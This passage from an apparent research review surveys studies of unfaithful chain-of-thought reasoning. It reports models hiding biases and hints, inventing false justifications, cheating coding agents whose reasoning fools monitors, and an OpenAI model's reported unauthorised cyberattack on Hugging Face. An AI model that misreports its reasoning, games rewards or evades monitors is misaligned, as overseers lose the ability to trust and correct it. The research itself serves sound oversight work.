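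*Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly distinguishes traces that state a wrong cause from traces that omit important parts of a decision. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) classify unfaithful traces by how they arise, as post-hoc reasoning, cover for hidden computation, or encoded messages. They point out that no single test detects all three.

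### Unmentioned factors in finished models

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven finished models for hidden factors in their decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested factors that might matter and wrote pairs of applications that differed in only one of them. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and was cited in the traces in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

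Adding a sentence about religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it called the ratio an insurmountable problem for one applicant but said the other applicant's strengths outweighed it. The hidden effects across all the models were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, so these factors changed some decisions, whereas nationality determined nearly all of them in the loan experiment.

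The researchers also compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with RLVR, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the loan task. The test excluded almost the same share of candidate factors for both models because those factors appeared openly in the models' stated reasoning (97.0% and 97.2%), and both models had the same number of hidden biases. This is only one pair of models, but it gives no sign that training a model to reason led it to state more of the factors behind its answers.

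### Hints that the trace leaves out

A hidden influence can also come from the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), researchers at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, some put it in fake metadata, and some told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its visible reasoning mentioned the hint.

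Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. On the group of prompts that included the unauthorised-access hint, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so rewarding length would have favoured leaving it out.

Some of the hints pointed to the right answer, which makes it harder to tell whether a model used the hint or solved the question itself. A judge also has to decide what counts as mentioning the hint. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the general finding that models often omitted it.

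The researchers expected training on harder tasks to help, because a model that relied more on its trace might also be more likely to mention a hint there. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome. The rate of hint mentions rose by 63% in relative terms on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training.

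Xiong and colleagues later found a similar pattern in smaller models, with most of the improvement in monitorability coming early. Nothing in the reward explains why the improvement should continue. If the training problems contained no hints, training could not have rewarded the models for mentioning one, so any improvement had to come from a more general habit of reasoning in writing.

The researchers also trained models on questions where the hint was wrong but choosing the hinted answer earned the reward. The models learned to choose it on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of test settings their traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The traces often contained a made-up argument for the wrong answer, so a monitor reading them would see a false reason for the choice. In one example, the trace favoured the right answer and then switched to the hinted one without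 explanation.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

Contradictions can also appear without a planted hint or special training. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" The models saw each question separately. Exactly one question in each pair has the answer yes, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong once.

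The researchers collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that kind had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And that lean had to favour the wrong answer to the question the model got wrong more often.

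One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no 198 times. In one trace, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. One of those traces argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

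GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of unfaithful pairs, at about 13%. The share was 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking.

That last figure is low partly because the model often declined to answer. On 27.1% of questions, at least one of its ten responses reached no conclusion. When the researchers raised the limit to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5% and unfaithful pairs became slightly more common. For some questions it had previously declined, the model wrote a longer trace and invented reasons to answer yes or no. The researchers also estimate that about 2% of their questions remain ambiguous after filtering, so some of the smallest rates could reflect questions with more than one defensible answer.

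The contradictions suggest that the model leaned towards an answer before finding an argument for it. But changing the order of a question could also change which facts the model recalls, so the researchers checked for this in the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs. In a median of 52% of these pairs, only the facts changed, such as the release date of a film. In a median of 18%, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which a difference in recall can't explain.

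Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found another kind of false account in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, was asked to find every positive integer $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. Its answer, $n = 1$, was correct, but its written reasoning contained no such examination. Reasoning models took unacknowledged shortcuts of this kind less often than ordinary models from the same three developers. The two groups differ in more than whether their training required reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement.

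### When reading the trace makes a monitor worse

A false reason doesn't prove that anyone was misled, because a monitor might recognise it as false. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether a monitor would be misled. They trained Llama 3 8B to prefer certain behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests or choosing a delayed payoff over an immediate one. The model had to reason between tags before answering, and received a format penalty if it didn't.

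At test time, the prompt included a set of principles that required the opposite of the trained behaviour. As training progressed, the model broke these principles more often and wrote more elaborate arguments that it was following them. In one trace, it concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the essay would make people angry and so help combat racism.

The monitor was an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B. Howe and Carroll counted the responses that it correctly flagged when given only the principles and the answer, but accepted when also given the trace. This count rose during training in all five settings. It leaves out any violations that the trace helped the monitor catch, so it doesn't measure the overall effect of giving the monitor traces.

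Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable monitor, was misled by at most two of about 60 responses at any stage of training. Using a more capable monitor therefore helps, but developers often use smaller models because they are faster and cheaper.

The prompt may have made the problem worse. Outside the harmful-request setting, it told the model to say which answer it thought was right before working through the principles, which encourages the model to justify an answer it has already chosen. When Howe and Carroll removed this instruction, the results usually moved in the same direction, though less smoothly. They also note that such a trace could faithfully record biased reasoning and still mislead a monitor.

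The reward never scored the content of these traces, but traces whose reasoning led the model to the rewarded behaviour received more reward than those that led it away. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses the incentives in agent training and also concludes that reward can favour motivated reasoning without evaluating the reasoning directly.

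Brodsky (2026) described research in the Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Shiromani and Richter (2026) found this weakness in monitors of coding agents that cheat, as reported in *A False Average*. Innocent-looking reasoning made little difference when the agent's actions revealed the cheating, but when the reasoning was the main clue, the monitor missed most of the cheating. Average accuracy hid the problem because most cases had revealing actions. In separate tests with live agents, however, a calibrated monitor caught nearly all the cheating.

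### Tasks that can't be done without writing

Most of these cases involved influences that a model could follow without writing anything. It can approve Canadians, copy a hint or lean towards "no" with an empty trace, so leaving out the cause doesn't hinder it. Scott Emmons and colleagues make the opposing case in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025). As Shiromani and Richter summarise it, a model that needs its trace to do something can't evade a monitor without revealing itself, unless it has substantial help, such as a human-written strategy.

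METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an August experiment on models that used clues to answer questions they couldn't otherwise have solved. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) questions whether most reasoning happens in visible text, but accepts that traces are useful to a monitor when harmful behaviour requires explicit step-by-step computation.

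Written steps make a hidden influence easier to detect when the model needs them to use that influence, which a hard question alone doesn't ensure. METR's result applies to clues that met this condition. Most of Anthropic's hints simply gave the answer, and copying an answer takes no more work on a hard question than on an easy one. So although Anthropic's models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, that finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR's.

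An incomplete trace can still help a monitor. When a trace supports one answer and then switches to another without explanation, a monitor can flag the switch even if it hasn't been given the hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues conclude that traces are often more useful for identifying unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. Traces can also reveal serious misbehaviour by agents. Davies and Bearman report that after an OpenAI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said its trace monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

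Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues note that even when a model needs its trace to solve a task, the trace may not contain everything that influences the answer. A model might need pages of correct written calculation to decide on a loan, yet the applicant's nationality could determine how much risk it accepts without appearing in the trace. METR's result covers only clues that a model must reason to use, so it doesn't extend to a preference like this, which requires no reasoning.

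The argument from necessity also covers fewer tasks as models such as GPT-6 Astra do more without a trace.
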